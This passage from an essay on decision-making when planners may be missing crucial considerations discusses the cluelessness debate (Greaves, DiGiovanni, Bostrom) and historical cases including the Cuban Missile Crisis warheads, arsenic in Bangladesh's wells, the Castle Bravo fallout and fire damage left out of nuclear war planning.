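The philosopher James Lenman had objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when we have no evidence favouring one over another. Unrestricted, the principle contradicts itself. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the chance that it is red is one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one in ten if you divide them into ten colours. Greaves replies that this rules out only the unrestricted principle. Doctors rely on some version of it when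 they interpret medical trials, and nobody rejects medicine for that reason. She admits she cannot state the correct restrictions. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

Greaves finds the complex cases harder. In these, we have some reasons to expect one act's indirect effects to be much better than another's, other reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Its evaluators count the deaths of small children it prevents, but saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not apply.

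She suggests representing this state of mind with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a donation has a direct benefit of 60, and the defensible estimates of its indirect effects run from −200 to +200. The total could then be anywhere from −140 to +260. An extra benefit of 5 would decide between two exactly balanced options, but here it would still leave unclear whether the total is positive or negative.

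But Greaves also gives a good reason to be suspicious of this. Governments deciding whether to raise taxes, and people deciding whether to take a job or give up caffeine, also have strong considerations on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people make a judgement and act on it. She thinks altruists may be wrong to feel paralysed, or their discomfort may really have another source.

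### Whether unawareness leaves altruists without guidance

Anthony DiGiovanni takes the argument much further in a series of essays for effective altruists. An impartial altruist gives weight to everyone an act affects, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) that such a person cannot compare any two strategies, and sets out the case in three premises in *Cluelessness* (2026).

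His normative premise is that preferring an act on impartial grounds requires a reason to think that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. Seeming good by some rule of thumb is not enough. One reply is to set aside whatever we are clueless about and decide on the rest. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) describes two versions of this reply, which Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé proposed in 2025. In the bottom-up version, we leave out each person for whom it is unclear which option is better and add up the effects on everyone else. In the top-down version, we look for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear.

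The two versions can give different verdicts. Suppose a policy gives Anna 10. It also takes 30 from either Ben or Carla and gives the other 10, and we have no idea which of them will lose. Because the effects on Ben and Carla are each unclear, under the bottom-up version we count only Anna and approve the policy. But the three of them together certainly lose 10, so under the top-down version we reject it. DiGiovanni objects to bracketing because the choice of grouping seems arbitrary, and in this example that choice determines whether we approve the policy.

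The conceptual premise is that if our picture of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds for ranking one act above another or for calling them equal. DiGiovanni quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares, who answers that we have to choose something anyway, so we may as well act on our best estimate. We do have to choose, but that doesn't give us a reason to prefer one option. Another critic, Lewis, points out that people forecast difficult political events better than chance, and thinks a similar process should give us guesses that are better than nothing. Their success shows that intuition can pick up more than we can spell out. But political forecasters find out whether they were right, while nobody has received feedback on estimates of the total value of the future.

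DiGiovanni's third premise, which he calls empirical, is that our picture really is that coarse. William MacAskill has replied that, for remote butterfly effects, unforeseen harms and benefits cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one new consequence should change what we believe about those still undiscovered, so we cannot assume perfect symmetry. A commenter, Robi Rahman, responded that if we know which way our estimates are off, we should correct them. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions and we do not know how to combine it.

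Ngo gives the best reply to the third premise, which is that we are unaware of many things in small decisions too, and nobody concludes from this that we are clueless about them. DiGiovanni holds that we are clueless once the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks everyday decisions don't reach that point, because we understand the mechanisms better and discoveries have reversed our conclusions less often. This criterion is reasonable, but it makes cluelessness a matter of degree. It gives the least guidance to someone trying to improve the whole future of the universe, and much more to a ministry trying to reduce drownings in one valley. DiGiovanni also accepts that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can guide an altruist who is clueless about total consequences.

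A new technology lies somewhere between the universe and the valley, so a planner may be able to give only a range for q, but a range can be enough to decide. In the previous section's example, where a plan was worth +100 without a reversing factor and −300 with one, searching first is the best choice for any q from about 7 to 36 percent, so a planner who can narrow q only to between 10 and 30 percent should search. If the range is 1 to 60 percent, the calculation doesn't settle what to do, and the planner is clueless in the sense that concerns DiGiovanni.

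### How recently people found the considerations we know about

Past discoveries offer one way to narrow that range. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill points out that it was only in the last few decades that people found many of the considerations that now seem most important for the long-run future. It would be a surprising coincidence if we had just found the last of them. He takes this as a reason to think that later people, who will know more, may be better placed to use our resources than we are. In a joint paper, he and Greaves imagine a well-meaning planner in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. The benefits of an earlier scientific revolution would not have occurred to them.

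Suppose researchers found eight major considerations in the past forty years, and one in four would have reversed the plan at hand. At the same rate, they would find an average of two more in the next decade, with about a 40 percent chance that at least one reverses the plan.

This estimate is weak, though better than none. The count depends on what the compiler of the list considers major, and recent ideas have had less time to be proved wrong. The recent burst of discoveries may reflect new attention, since hardly anyone worked on these questions before, or new concepts, which Bostrom thinks may not yet be exhausted. The rate could fall as the easy discoveries run out. A discovery may also confirm the present plan, so the example includes a separate figure of one in four.

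### Bostrom's responses

Bostrom has no clear-cut answer to what people should do if they suspect they are missing crucial considerations, but he lists six things that seem plausibly worth doing a little of.

He advises against hasty action, especially irrevocable action. Waiting has option value for unknown factors as well as known ones, but someone guarding against unknown factors does not know what to watch for. The conservationist who releases a few moths on an island will learn little if she inspects only the cactus, so she needs somebody to look at everything else that grows there.

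The advice to discount radical new arguments is also on his list. Bostrom gives no numbers, but the reasoning is easy to work through. Suppose a plan looks worth +100 until a new argument makes it look worth −100. Suppose also that later arguments overturned half of all such reversals in the past and restored the original value. The plan's expected value is then

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (+100) = 0

So the planner should move the estimate from +100 to somewhere near 0. If later arguments had overturned only one reversal in five, the new estimate would be −60. Awareness Reflection supports the same step, because a planner who expects later discoveries to undo half of a change should allow for that now.

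It is hard to know which past reversals to count. A drill core that shows gypsum under a dam is much less likely to be overturned than a philosophical argument about population, so it should be discounted less. Some reversals that still stand will be overturned later, so the observed share of overturned reversals is probably too low. A minister who discounts the case against a dam also has to discount surprising arguments in its favour by the same rule, though it is tempting to discount only the unwelcome arguments.

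Bostrom also recommends paying for more analysis. The usual objection is that searching endlessly is itself a decision. DiGiovanni quotes Soares's remark that delaying and gathering information are still "part of the bet". In a field where a reversal turns up every few years, a funder who waits until no more are likely has in practice decided never to fund anything.

The shrinkage example suggests when to stop looking for new arguments. When the plan's expected value is near 0, learning for certain whether it is worth +100 or −100 would be worth 50, because the planner could go ahead in the good case and drop the plan in the bad one. But another argument of the same quality is worth almost nothing, because later arguments will overturn half of such arguments and leave the plan's expected value near 0, whichever way the new one points. The planner should seek evidence that is harder to overturn,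 such as an experiment or a trial, and if none is available, stop searching and decide on other grounds.

Some missing considerations concern values rather than facts. For these, Bostrom suggests an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the probability that it is true, and the delegates bargain. Suppose 60 delegates care only about total welfare and want a dam, while 40 think it wrong to flood a village against its people's will. They might settle on a lower dam that spares the village. This keeps a planner from relying entirely on one theory, but it can't account for a moral theory that nobody has thought of, because that theory would have no delegates.

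He also suggests giving more weight to nearer and more convenient aims. Someone with both selfish and altruistic aims, whose altruistic reasoning keeps reversing, might act on the selfish aims until that reasoning settles. A government could similarly prefer benefits it can check within a decade. This makes decisions easier, but the distant effects still happen, and a planner who cares about them would be leaving them out of the decision.

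Bostrom's last suggestion is to build up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, with less emphasis on gaining powers and more on the tendency to use them well. Better judgement is useful for many purposes, so this seems more robust than any particular project. He concedes that a crucial consideration against it could also be discovered. DiGiovanni thinks his own argument still applies if we leave the problem to wiser successors, because we cannot foresee or control well enough how our efforts will affect them.

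### Signposts

Bostrom also uses his chess analogy to ask what an altruist should look for, as a chess player looks at material and the safety of the king. He calls the candidates signposts. For something to be a good signpost, we must be able to tell whether an act increases or reduces it, and we need strong reasons to believe that more of it is good, or that more of it is bad.

These requirements pull against each other. More expected value is good by definition, but someone choosing between two policies cannot see which has more of it. The number of people in a lecture room is easy to see, but it is hard to say whether the world needs more people in that room. Bostrom postpones the question of how much anyone can influence a signpost until its direction is clear. His guesses in 2014 included these:

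| Signpost | Bostrom's guess | Reason or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Faster progress in computer hardware | Bad | It would bring AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding. If another technology were about to cause extinction, it might be worth the gamble. |
| Faster progress on controlling AI | Good | He gives no opposing argument. |
| More international peace and cooperation | Good | He gives no opposing argument. |
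| Faster economic growth | Unclear | People who have thought hard about it disagree. |
| Preventing disasters that fall short of extinction | Good, tentatively | Smaller disasters might lead people to build better safeguards. |

The analogy is weakest on where the weights come from. Chess masters and computers learned theirs from many games with known results, whereas nobody has seen how even one civilisation's long-run future turns out. The directions in the table rest on arguments, and new arguments can reverse them. Writing them down is still useful. If a ministry has recorded that it approved twelve projects because they would speed up economic growth, and somebody then shows that faster growth is harmful, the ministry knows which twelve decisions to reopen.

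## Historical cases in which the decision-makers did not know

In 1962 some of President Kennedy's advisers recommended attacking Cuba without knowing that Soviet forces there had tactical nuclear weapons. Aid agencies sank wells in Bangladesh without knowing that the groundwater contained arsenic, and American scientists set off a hydrogen bomb in 1954 without knowing where the fallout would land. These cases are famous because they ended badly or nearly did, so they can show how planners miss a crucial consideration but not how often they do. In each case, it is harder than popular accounts suggest to say what the planners could have found out, and what they would have done differently had they known.

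### Cuba, 1962

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Once operational, the missiles could reach the major cities of the East Coast. He asked a group of about fifteen senior officials, known as the ExComm, to work out a response. They narrowed the options to an air strike on the sites, which would almost certainly have led to an invasion, and a naval blockade, which they called a quarantine.

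None of them knew that Soviet troops on the island also had tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range and meant for the battlefield. The National Security Archive (2013), which publishes declassified documents, counts 98 of these warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 for bomber aircraft. Larger totals include the warheads for the long-range missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* gives 158, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, gave 162, apparently because he added four nuclear torpedoes on submarines.

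McNamara described how the advice changed in Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, published for the fortieth anniversary:

| Date | What most advisers favoured | What Kennedy did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | An immediate air strike | Told them to debate the alternatives without him |
| End of that week | No agreement, so they prepared both options | Called a final review |
| 21 October | An air strike | Chose the quarantine, which began on 24 October |
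| 27 October | An air strike on 29 October and an invasion a week later | Kept looking for a settlement |

On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

These are one participant's memories after forty years, but they suggest what knowing about the warheads would have changed. At the meeting on 21 October, Kennedy asked General Walter Sweeney, who would have led the air strike, whether his aircraft could destroy every missile. Sweeney said he could not rule out that one or two would survive and be fired. McNamara felt at once that this settled the matter in favour of starting with the quarantine. If Kennedy held back because one missile might survive, he would hardly have landed troops within range of 98 more warheads.

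The generals might have gone ahead with an invasion of Cuba even if they had known that battlefield nuclear weapons were there. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed the possibility of such weapons in a memorandum of 2 November 1962, which appears in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Planners expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days of a non-nuclear invasion. Taylor wrote that there was no experience on which to base an estimate if the defenders used nuclear weapons. He still called the invasion plans adequate and feasible as long as the defenders did not use them, and promised overwhelming nuclear retaliation if they did.

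By the test used for the dam, Kennedy's main decision was not a case of neglect, because the quarantine would have been the right choice with or without the warheads. The advice to attack was a case of neglect, and the terms on which Kennedy settled probably were too. The deal of 28 October covered the weapons that Washington called offensive, and US officials did not ask for the removal of the tactical warheads because they did not know about them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, Moscow had agreed orally that summer to hand the tactical weapons over to Cuba. All of them were still on the island when the United States ended the quarantine on 20 November. They left on 1 December only because the Soviet envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, had concluded after three weeks with Fidel Castro that Moscow could not control him.

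An invasion would have been more dangerous if Soviet officers could fire the warheads without asking Moscow. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, said at a conference in Havana in January 1992 that they could have done so if the Americans landed. American policymakers first learned of the warheads at that conference, and McNamara had to hold on to a table to steady himself. Gribkov produced a draft order from September 1962 that would have let local commanders use tactical nuclear weapons against an American attack if they could not reach Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it, but Gribkov and other veterans said he gave the same instruction orally.

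Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, denies that the Soviet commander, General Issa Pliev, ever had this authority. He cites cables of 22 and 25 October that prohibited nuclear use without Moscow's permission. On 26 October, Pliev asked for authority to prepare the tactical missiles for launch, and Moscow refused. The next day, Defense Minister Malinovsky wrote to him, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow (Malinovsky 1962, *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*). The National Security Archive takes this as indirect evidence that officers in Cuba believed they had permission, since otherwise Moscow would not have been so worried. The word "confirm" fits Kramer's account better, because it implies that the ban already existed.

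Either way, the ban was in force by 29 October, when the Joint Chiefs wanted to start bombing, but it might not have held under bombardment. The weapons had no technical locks, so only discipline along the chain of command prevented their use, and on 27 October Soviet troops had shot down an American spy plane against Moscow's orders. McNamara's belief that an invasion force would "almost surely" have been attacked with nuclear weapons is probably too confident, but a much lower risk would still have been enough to rule out an invasion.

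The Americans could have known that the warheads might be there, though not how many. On 25 October a reconnaissance flight photographed a Luna launcher, which can fire either nuclear or ordinary warheads. Planners discounted the possibility that nuclear warheads for it were on the island or that anyone would use them. Analysts also mistook the cruise missiles for a non-nuclear coastal defence type. The Americans never saw the warheads for the long-range missiles either, but according to the National Security Archive, planners assumed that those were present. They could have assumed the same about the Luna warheads without a new photograph.

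Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later wrote that if the advisers had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. McNamara's account of the first day supports him. If events had moved ten times as fast, the thirteen days of the crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. The extra time let the advisers develop the quarantine and let the president question the man who would have led the strike. The advisers still did not learn of the warheads. They used the time to compare options, and nobody investigated why there was a Luna launcher in Cuba.

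The ignorance did no harm in the end, but Castro told McNamara in 1992 that he would have agreed to the use of nuclear weapons against an invasion, and that he had expected Cuba to disappear as a result.

### The wells of Bangladesh

Bacteria in ponds and other surface water used to sicken and kill many people in Bangladesh, especially small children. In the 1970s UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, and the government began to install tube wells. A tube well is a pipe about five centimetres wide, usually less than 200 metres deep, with a hand pump on top. The wells were cheap enough for private firms to sink millions more. By 1997 UNICEF could report that it had beaten its target of bringing "safe" water to 80 percent of the population by 2000.

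Nobody tested the wells for arsenic, which occurs naturally in the groundwater. In *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh*, Smith, Lingas and Rahman call the result the largest mass poisoning of a population in history. In 1998 the British Geological Survey took 2,022 water samples in 41 districts; 35 percent exceeded the national limit of 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre, and 8.4 percent exceeded 300. The Survey estimated that about 21 million people were drinking water above the national limit. The number roughly doubles under the World Health Organization's stricter limit of 10 micrograms. *Identifying the Hidden Costs of a Public Health Success* reports contamination in 59 of the country's 64 districts.

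Skin lesions typically take about ten years to develop, and cancers more than twenty. Using evidence from other countries, Smith and colleagues estimate that one in ten people who drink water with 500 micrograms of arsenic per litre may eventually die of cancer caused by the arsenic. If the risk is proportional to the concentration, it is one in a hundred at 50 micrograms. On that assumption, at least 210,000 of the 21 million people whose water exceeds the national limit would eventually die of such cancers. This rough figure also assumes that people keep drinking the water for decades, and that Bangladeshis are as vulnerable as the people of Taiwan and Chile, where much of the evidence comes from.

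Even if the planners had known about the arsenic, they would have had no reason to leave children drinking from ponds. Nearly two-thirds of the samples in 1998 were within the national limit, so the sensible change would have been to test every well and close or replace those above it. Knowing about the arsenic would have reversed the decision to use a village well with 500 micrograms per litre, but it would only have added this step to the programme as a whole.

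It is debatable whether the planners of the 1970s could have known about the arsenic. Smith and colleagues say that engineers did not then recognise arsenic as a problem in water supplies, and standard tests did not include it. But researchers in Taiwan had linked arsenic in well water to skin cancer in 1968, so specialists elsewhere knew of the danger.

Ignorance was a weaker excuse by the 1980s. In 1983 K. C. Saha, a dermatologist in Calcutta, identified the first patients whose skin lesions came from arsenic in wells in West Bengal, across the border from Bangladesh. By 1987 doctors had also identified several patients from Bangladesh. Officials confirmed contamination there only in 1993, and people went on sinking wells in the meantime. The arsenic had gone undiscovered in the 1970s, but by the late 1980s doctors in Calcutta knew about it and the information was not reaching the people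 who built the wells.

The British Geological Survey could have found the arsenic in 1992, when it tested samples from about 150 Bangladeshi wells for other elements but not for arsenic. It already had the water, so one more test would have cost little. In the search formula, c was tiny compared with L. A villager with arsenic poisoning, Binod Sutradhar, sued the Survey's parent body, the Natural Environment Research Council, on the ground that the Survey's report had led the authorities to think the water was safe. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ended the case, Sutradhar v NERC, without a trial. The judges ruled on legal liability, not on whether the test was worth doing. They held that the Survey owed no duty of care to the people who drank the water, because it neither controlled the supply nor was responsible for making it safe.

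### What happened when people left the wells

Once the arsenic was discovered, a huge public health campaign urged people to stop drinking from contaminated wells. About a fifth of the population switched from wells in their own yards to sources that were further away and more likely to contain faecal bacteria.

*Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2019) compared households that had a reason to abandon their wells with households in the same villages that did not. After the campaign, child mortality was 46 percent higher in the households with a reason to switch, and adult mortality rose too.

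This makes the wells a real deliberation ladder:

1. Sink the wells, because pond water kills children.
2. Abandon the contaminated wells, because arsenic causes cancer.
3. Let small children go on drinking from them, because the water that replaces them is more likely to kill a child.

Most rungs in Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder are predictions. Here each rung is based on deaths that somebody has counted or could count, so we can ask how well the evidence supports the third.

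In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the same researchers report that arsenic had no measurable effect on adult life expectancy in their setting. They conclude that this strengthens the case for promoting shallow wells, at least for young children, even where the water may contain arsenic. The finding on adults needs some caution, because a study can easily miss cancers that take more than twenty years to develop. The mortality comparison also assumes that households with contaminated and clean wells would have fared alike without the campaign. This is plausible for neighbours, because a family cannot see or taste arsenic when it chooses where to sink a well.

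Another study of the campaign, described in a column in Ideas for India, found that mothers in contaminated areas breastfed for longer afterwards, probably because they were worried about the water, and that infant health improved. Both results could be right, because a baby who drinks only breast milk avoids the arsenic and bacteria in water. The danger from a dirtier source begins when the child starts to drink water.

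The third rung probably holds for some wells and not for others. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 children in a village die before the age of five. A rise of 46 percent means 23 more deaths. On the proportional assumption above, a lifetime of drinking water with 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre would kill about 10 people in every 1,000, and water with 500 micrograms would kill about 100. Leaving the well would then cause more deaths than it prevented at 50 micrograms, but not at 500. The children would also die decades earlier than the cancer patients, and so lose more years of life. A campaign that gives the same advice for every well above the limit cannot be right in both cases. Families would not face this trade-off if they had a clean well close to the house.

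### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954, an American task force of soldiers and scientists set off a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. At a briefing the night before, they had concluded that the inhabited atolls to the east would be safe. According to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024), planners expected an explosion equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, but it was equivalent to 15 million. Within five hours, potentially lethal radioactive debris was falling on the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away.

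The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. Only about 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, and the designers supposedly treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert. But fast neutrons can turn lithium-7 into tritium as well, and each such reaction releases another neutron that can make still more. Ord and colleagues also rely on this explanation.

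The popular explanation, that physicists overlooked how much lithium-7 would add to the yield, is apparently wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), who work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, agree in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. One of the first papers on the reaction came out on the day of the test, and its estimate of how readily one form of the reaction happens was about a seventh of the modern value. By July Los Alamos had a figure close to today's. But when Los Alamos scientists simulated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield. Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, got similar results with its own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other error, perhaps in the equations for how the bomb's materials behave under extreme conditions,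 and think the real reason may never be fully understood. Outsiders cannot repeat these calculations, but similar results from two laboratories with separate codes are better evidence than recollections handed down through popular histories.

The size of the explosion also mattered less to the islanders than the width of its cloud. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history, reports that eleven days before the test the designers had named 15 megatons as the possible maximum. They did not expect it, but told the task force to allow for it in its safety planning. The history also argues that a bomb of the expected size would still have contaminated the atolls, because the size of the mushroom cloud does not depend strongly on the yield. It compares Bravo with Castle Union, a 7-megaton test in April, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes. Bravo's was 75 miles wide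 by then, so the two were less alike than the history suggests. But the task force had planned for a column of debris 15 miles wide, and even Union's cloud was three times that.

The task force did not know how much debris would fall out of the stratosphere, or how fast. Its planners assumed that most of the debris that rose that high would drift there until it was harmless, and that any particles that fell would take more than twelve hours to land. Instead, the top of the cloud spread to about 100 miles across, and coarse grains of radioactive coral fell from it within hours. If the planners had moved the edge of their predicted danger zone out by about 40 miles to allow for this, the zone would have included both Rongelap and neighbouring Rongerik.

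With this knowledge, the task force could have evacuated the atolls before the test. Firing the bomb from a barge in deep water, as it did in four of the six Castle tests, would have thrown up fewer large particles. But this bomb needed extensive instruments on land, so evacuation was the more likely change. The task force's policy was to protect people against the largest possible yield, which is good reason to think it would have acted on the knowledge.

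The planners had built in several safety margins. They counted fallout for twelve hours instead of the six that experience suggested, included smaller particles than usual, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. These corrections were sensible, but the forecast's main assumption was false, so the planners were like Bostrom's hiker reading the needle more carefully after the magnet has come loose.

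The planners of Castle Bravo had a clue that their understanding of fallout was incomplete. After the 10.4-megaton Ivy Mike test on a reef in the Marshall Islands in 1952, scientists could account for only about 5 percent of the debris, and many concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein 2013) points out that Mike had produced a lot of very similar contamination, but the wind carried it over open sea, and monitoring seems to have been done only on islands. In July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the sampling flights at Mike, reported possible fallout from the top of its cloud, but the planners regarded the question as academic.

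Before Bravo, the task force could probably have found out where the debris went by surveying the sea after Mike, or after a smaller test on a reef. Oceanographers organized such a survey at short notice after Bravo and mapped the fallout from the Castle Yankee test, which took place only two months later. Wellerstein calls the Bravo disaster "utterly avoidable", even allowing for the uncertainty about yield and weather. Kunkle and Ristvet judge the task force less harshly, but their evidence about Mike's missing debris supports him on this point.

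Not every warning deserved attention. The task force's weather officer, Commander Elbert Pate, thought that hydrogen bombs might set off typhoons. The scientific director sought other opinions and rightly gave Pate's warning little weight. Pate was also one of the strongest believers in the theory that debris stays in the stratosphere. He wanted to relax the rule on wind direction, but his superiors refused.

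Months before the test, Navy scientists scaled up the fallout from a small explosion in Nevada, and their map wrongly showed the inhabited atolls well outside the fallout area. After the test an Air Force officer, Lieutenant Colonel Lulejian, wrote that simple scaling of this kind would have revealed the danger. A review board that had only his letter would have blamed the task force for skipping the calculation.

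About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, according to Kunkle and Ristvet. The Americans evacuated more than 230 people, including 28 of their own servicemen. The fallout also hit the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of them died, though his medical treatment may have contributed to his death. The people of Rongelap went home in 1957 and left again in 1985 because the atoll was still contaminated. An article by the journalist Andrew Daniels cites a projection that fallout from nuclear testing may account for 55 percent of cancers among the 82 people exposed there and on nearby Ailinginae. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, Bravo also had the unplanned effect of angering the public, which contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

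## Historical cases in which the factor was known

American nuclear war planners knew that atomic bombs start fires, but for decades they counted only blast damage. Much of Hiroshima had burned down, and senior officials later reminded the planners of this in writing. Unlike the people who sank wells in Bangladesh or planned Castle Bravo, these planners knew the relevant fact and left it out. President Nixon's advisers had also been warned when they let both superpowers put several warheads on each missile. In other cases people acted on what they knew. Physicists checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere before they tested one, and governments phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

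### Fire damage in nuclear planning

A nuclear explosion knocks buildings down with a wave of compressed air and sets them alight with intense heat. Lynn Eden, a nuclear historian at Stanford University, described the effects of a 300-kiloton weapon, about twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. According to *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), the blast would crush the Pentagon and knock down buildings nearby, but within tens of minutes a single fire would cover a much larger area of 40 to 65 square miles.

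Eden traces the omission to how the Air Force had learned to solve problems. Its doctrine in the Second World War was precision bombing, so its analysts wanted to know how much force would bring down a particular building. They asked the same question at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By the early 1950s they had a system that gave each kind of target a Vulnerability Number and predicted blast damage quite accurately. Because the method worked, they used the nuclear tests of that decade to improve it. Before one test in March 1953, the testers made a house highly fire-resistant to measure the damage from blast alone. Eden calls this way of defining a problem an organisational frame. CISAC's *Whole World on Fire*, a Stanford research centre's summary of her book, describes a "self-reinforcing fallacy" in which a capable organisation concentrates on what it does well and ends up with a poor picture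 of the world.

The planners were warned about fire. In 1952 analysts at RAND, the Air Force's civilian research arm, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city should be expected to cause a firestorm as far as four miles out. In 1960 the military drew up its first joint plan for nuclear war. Navy head Admiral Arleigh Burke, defence secretary Thomas Gates and presidential science adviser George Kistiakowsky objected that it counted only blast. Kistiakowsky thought the plan would produce "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". President Eisenhower told an aide that Kistiakowsky's briefing had "frightened the devil out of me".

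But Eisenhower had less than two months left in office. Gates sent a memorandum to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 20 January 1961, the day the administration ended. In June the planning staff concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur" and went on planning for blast alone. The physicist Harold Brode began studying the question in the late 1970s, and in 1983 he and Richard Small argued that fire damage could be as predictable as blast damage. His team developed a method that the planners could have used. In the early 1990s Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled the research, saying "Fire is gravy," by which he meant that it made everything worse for the enemy and nobody needed to measure it.

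Eden's critics think she is too hard on the planners. In *Whole World on Fire*, a review of her book for *Physics Today*, Zimmerman (2005) objected that a skilled planner would explode the weapon higher to spread the blast over a larger area. He added that blast destroyed far more of Hiroshima than fire did, that nobody could reliably calculate mass fires before the 1980s, and that Eden mistook inertia for a conspiracy.

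Brode answered him in the same magazine, in *Book Review on Fire* (Brode, 2005). He admitted that he was not disinterested, since Eden relies on his work. He defended the low burst as a sensible way to attack a building with several floors underground. He also pointed out that blast itself starts fires when it wrecks buildings full of flammable material, and that the recorded fire damage at Hiroshima agrees with modern predictions.

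The dispute over Hiroshima matters less than it seems to, because heat's reach grows faster than blast's as bombs get bigger. Blast's reach grows roughly with the cube root of a bomb's power, and heat's reach in clear air grows roughly with the square root. A bomb twenty times as powerful therefore sends its blast about 2.7 times as far and its heat about 4.5 times as far. Haze would reduce heat's reach, but fire could easily have been the lesser danger in 1945 and the greater one by 1960. Zimmerman himself writes that weapons above about 100 kilotons are useful mainly for starting fires.

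His charge about conspiracy is also mistaken. Eden's explanation doesn't require one. She describes something closer to inertia, and Brode, who spent decades on this work, doubted that there was a conspiracy. Of the documents Burr collected, the one most suggestive of a conspiracy is a 1957 letter in which Captain John Morse complained that the Pentagon had suppressed a study and destroyed every copy. The study had concluded that lower-yield weapons would be enough if planners counted all the effects of an explosion. But this is one officer's account, and the only extra effect he mentions is fallout.

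Zimmerman's point about the missing calculations is much stronger. Suppose there is an even chance that fire doubles the area a weapon destroys, and that otherwise it adds nothing. A planner who must be 90 percent sure of destroying a target is right to count on the blast alone. But a president who asks how many people the attack will kill needs an estimate that includes fire, because the expected area is one and a half times what the blast alone would destroy. Leaving out fire is reckless when estimating deaths, even though it is cautious when planning to destroy a target, and the planners used the same figures for both.

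Eden (2004) claims in *City on Fire* that ignoring fire let the planners demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. Burr reports her "very conservative estimate" that mass fires double the damage from modern weapons. She gives a higher figure in FSI's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*, which quotes her as saying that a firestorm would reach two to five times as far as the blast. That would mean at least four times the area.

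Even doubling the area that each warhead burns would not have halved the arsenal. If a plan assigned 500 warheads to cities and 500 to underground missile silos, the doubling might free 250 of the first group but none of the second, because a fire above ground does little to a silo. The planners might also have assigned the freed warheads to more targets. They probably overstated how many weapons some tasks required, but it is much less certain that the United States would otherwise have built far fewer.

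In Eden's account, the failure was one of weighing, because the planners knew about fire but their formula left it out. CISAC's *Underestimating nuclear weapons' effects can cause tragic repetition of past errors* says that physicists' understanding is not enough until somebody builds it into war-planning procedures. In Zimmerman's account, the failure was partly one of discovery, since the planners knew that fires happened but not how to predict them. That defence holds fairly well for the 1950s and 1960s, but not for Colley, who had Brode's method. Eisenhower's difficulty was one of action, because he accepted the criticism too late to change the plan.

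### Several warheads on each missile

A MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) is one of several warheads that a single missile carries to different targets. The United States had MIRVs ready by 1970, before the Soviet Union had tested any. The two countries were then negotiating SALT I, the 1972 agreements that limited missiles and missile defences but not MIRVs.

MIRVs gave an advantage to whichever side fired first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead on each missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos and has no missiles left, while the victim has 500. With three warheads on each, the attacker can hit all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. In a crisis, each government would have reason to fire first.

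Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser during the negotiations, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had considered "more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970 what MIRVs would lead to. Taken at face value, his remark means that he knew the consequences of MIRVs were a consideration but did not think them through far enough to see that they called for a different policy.

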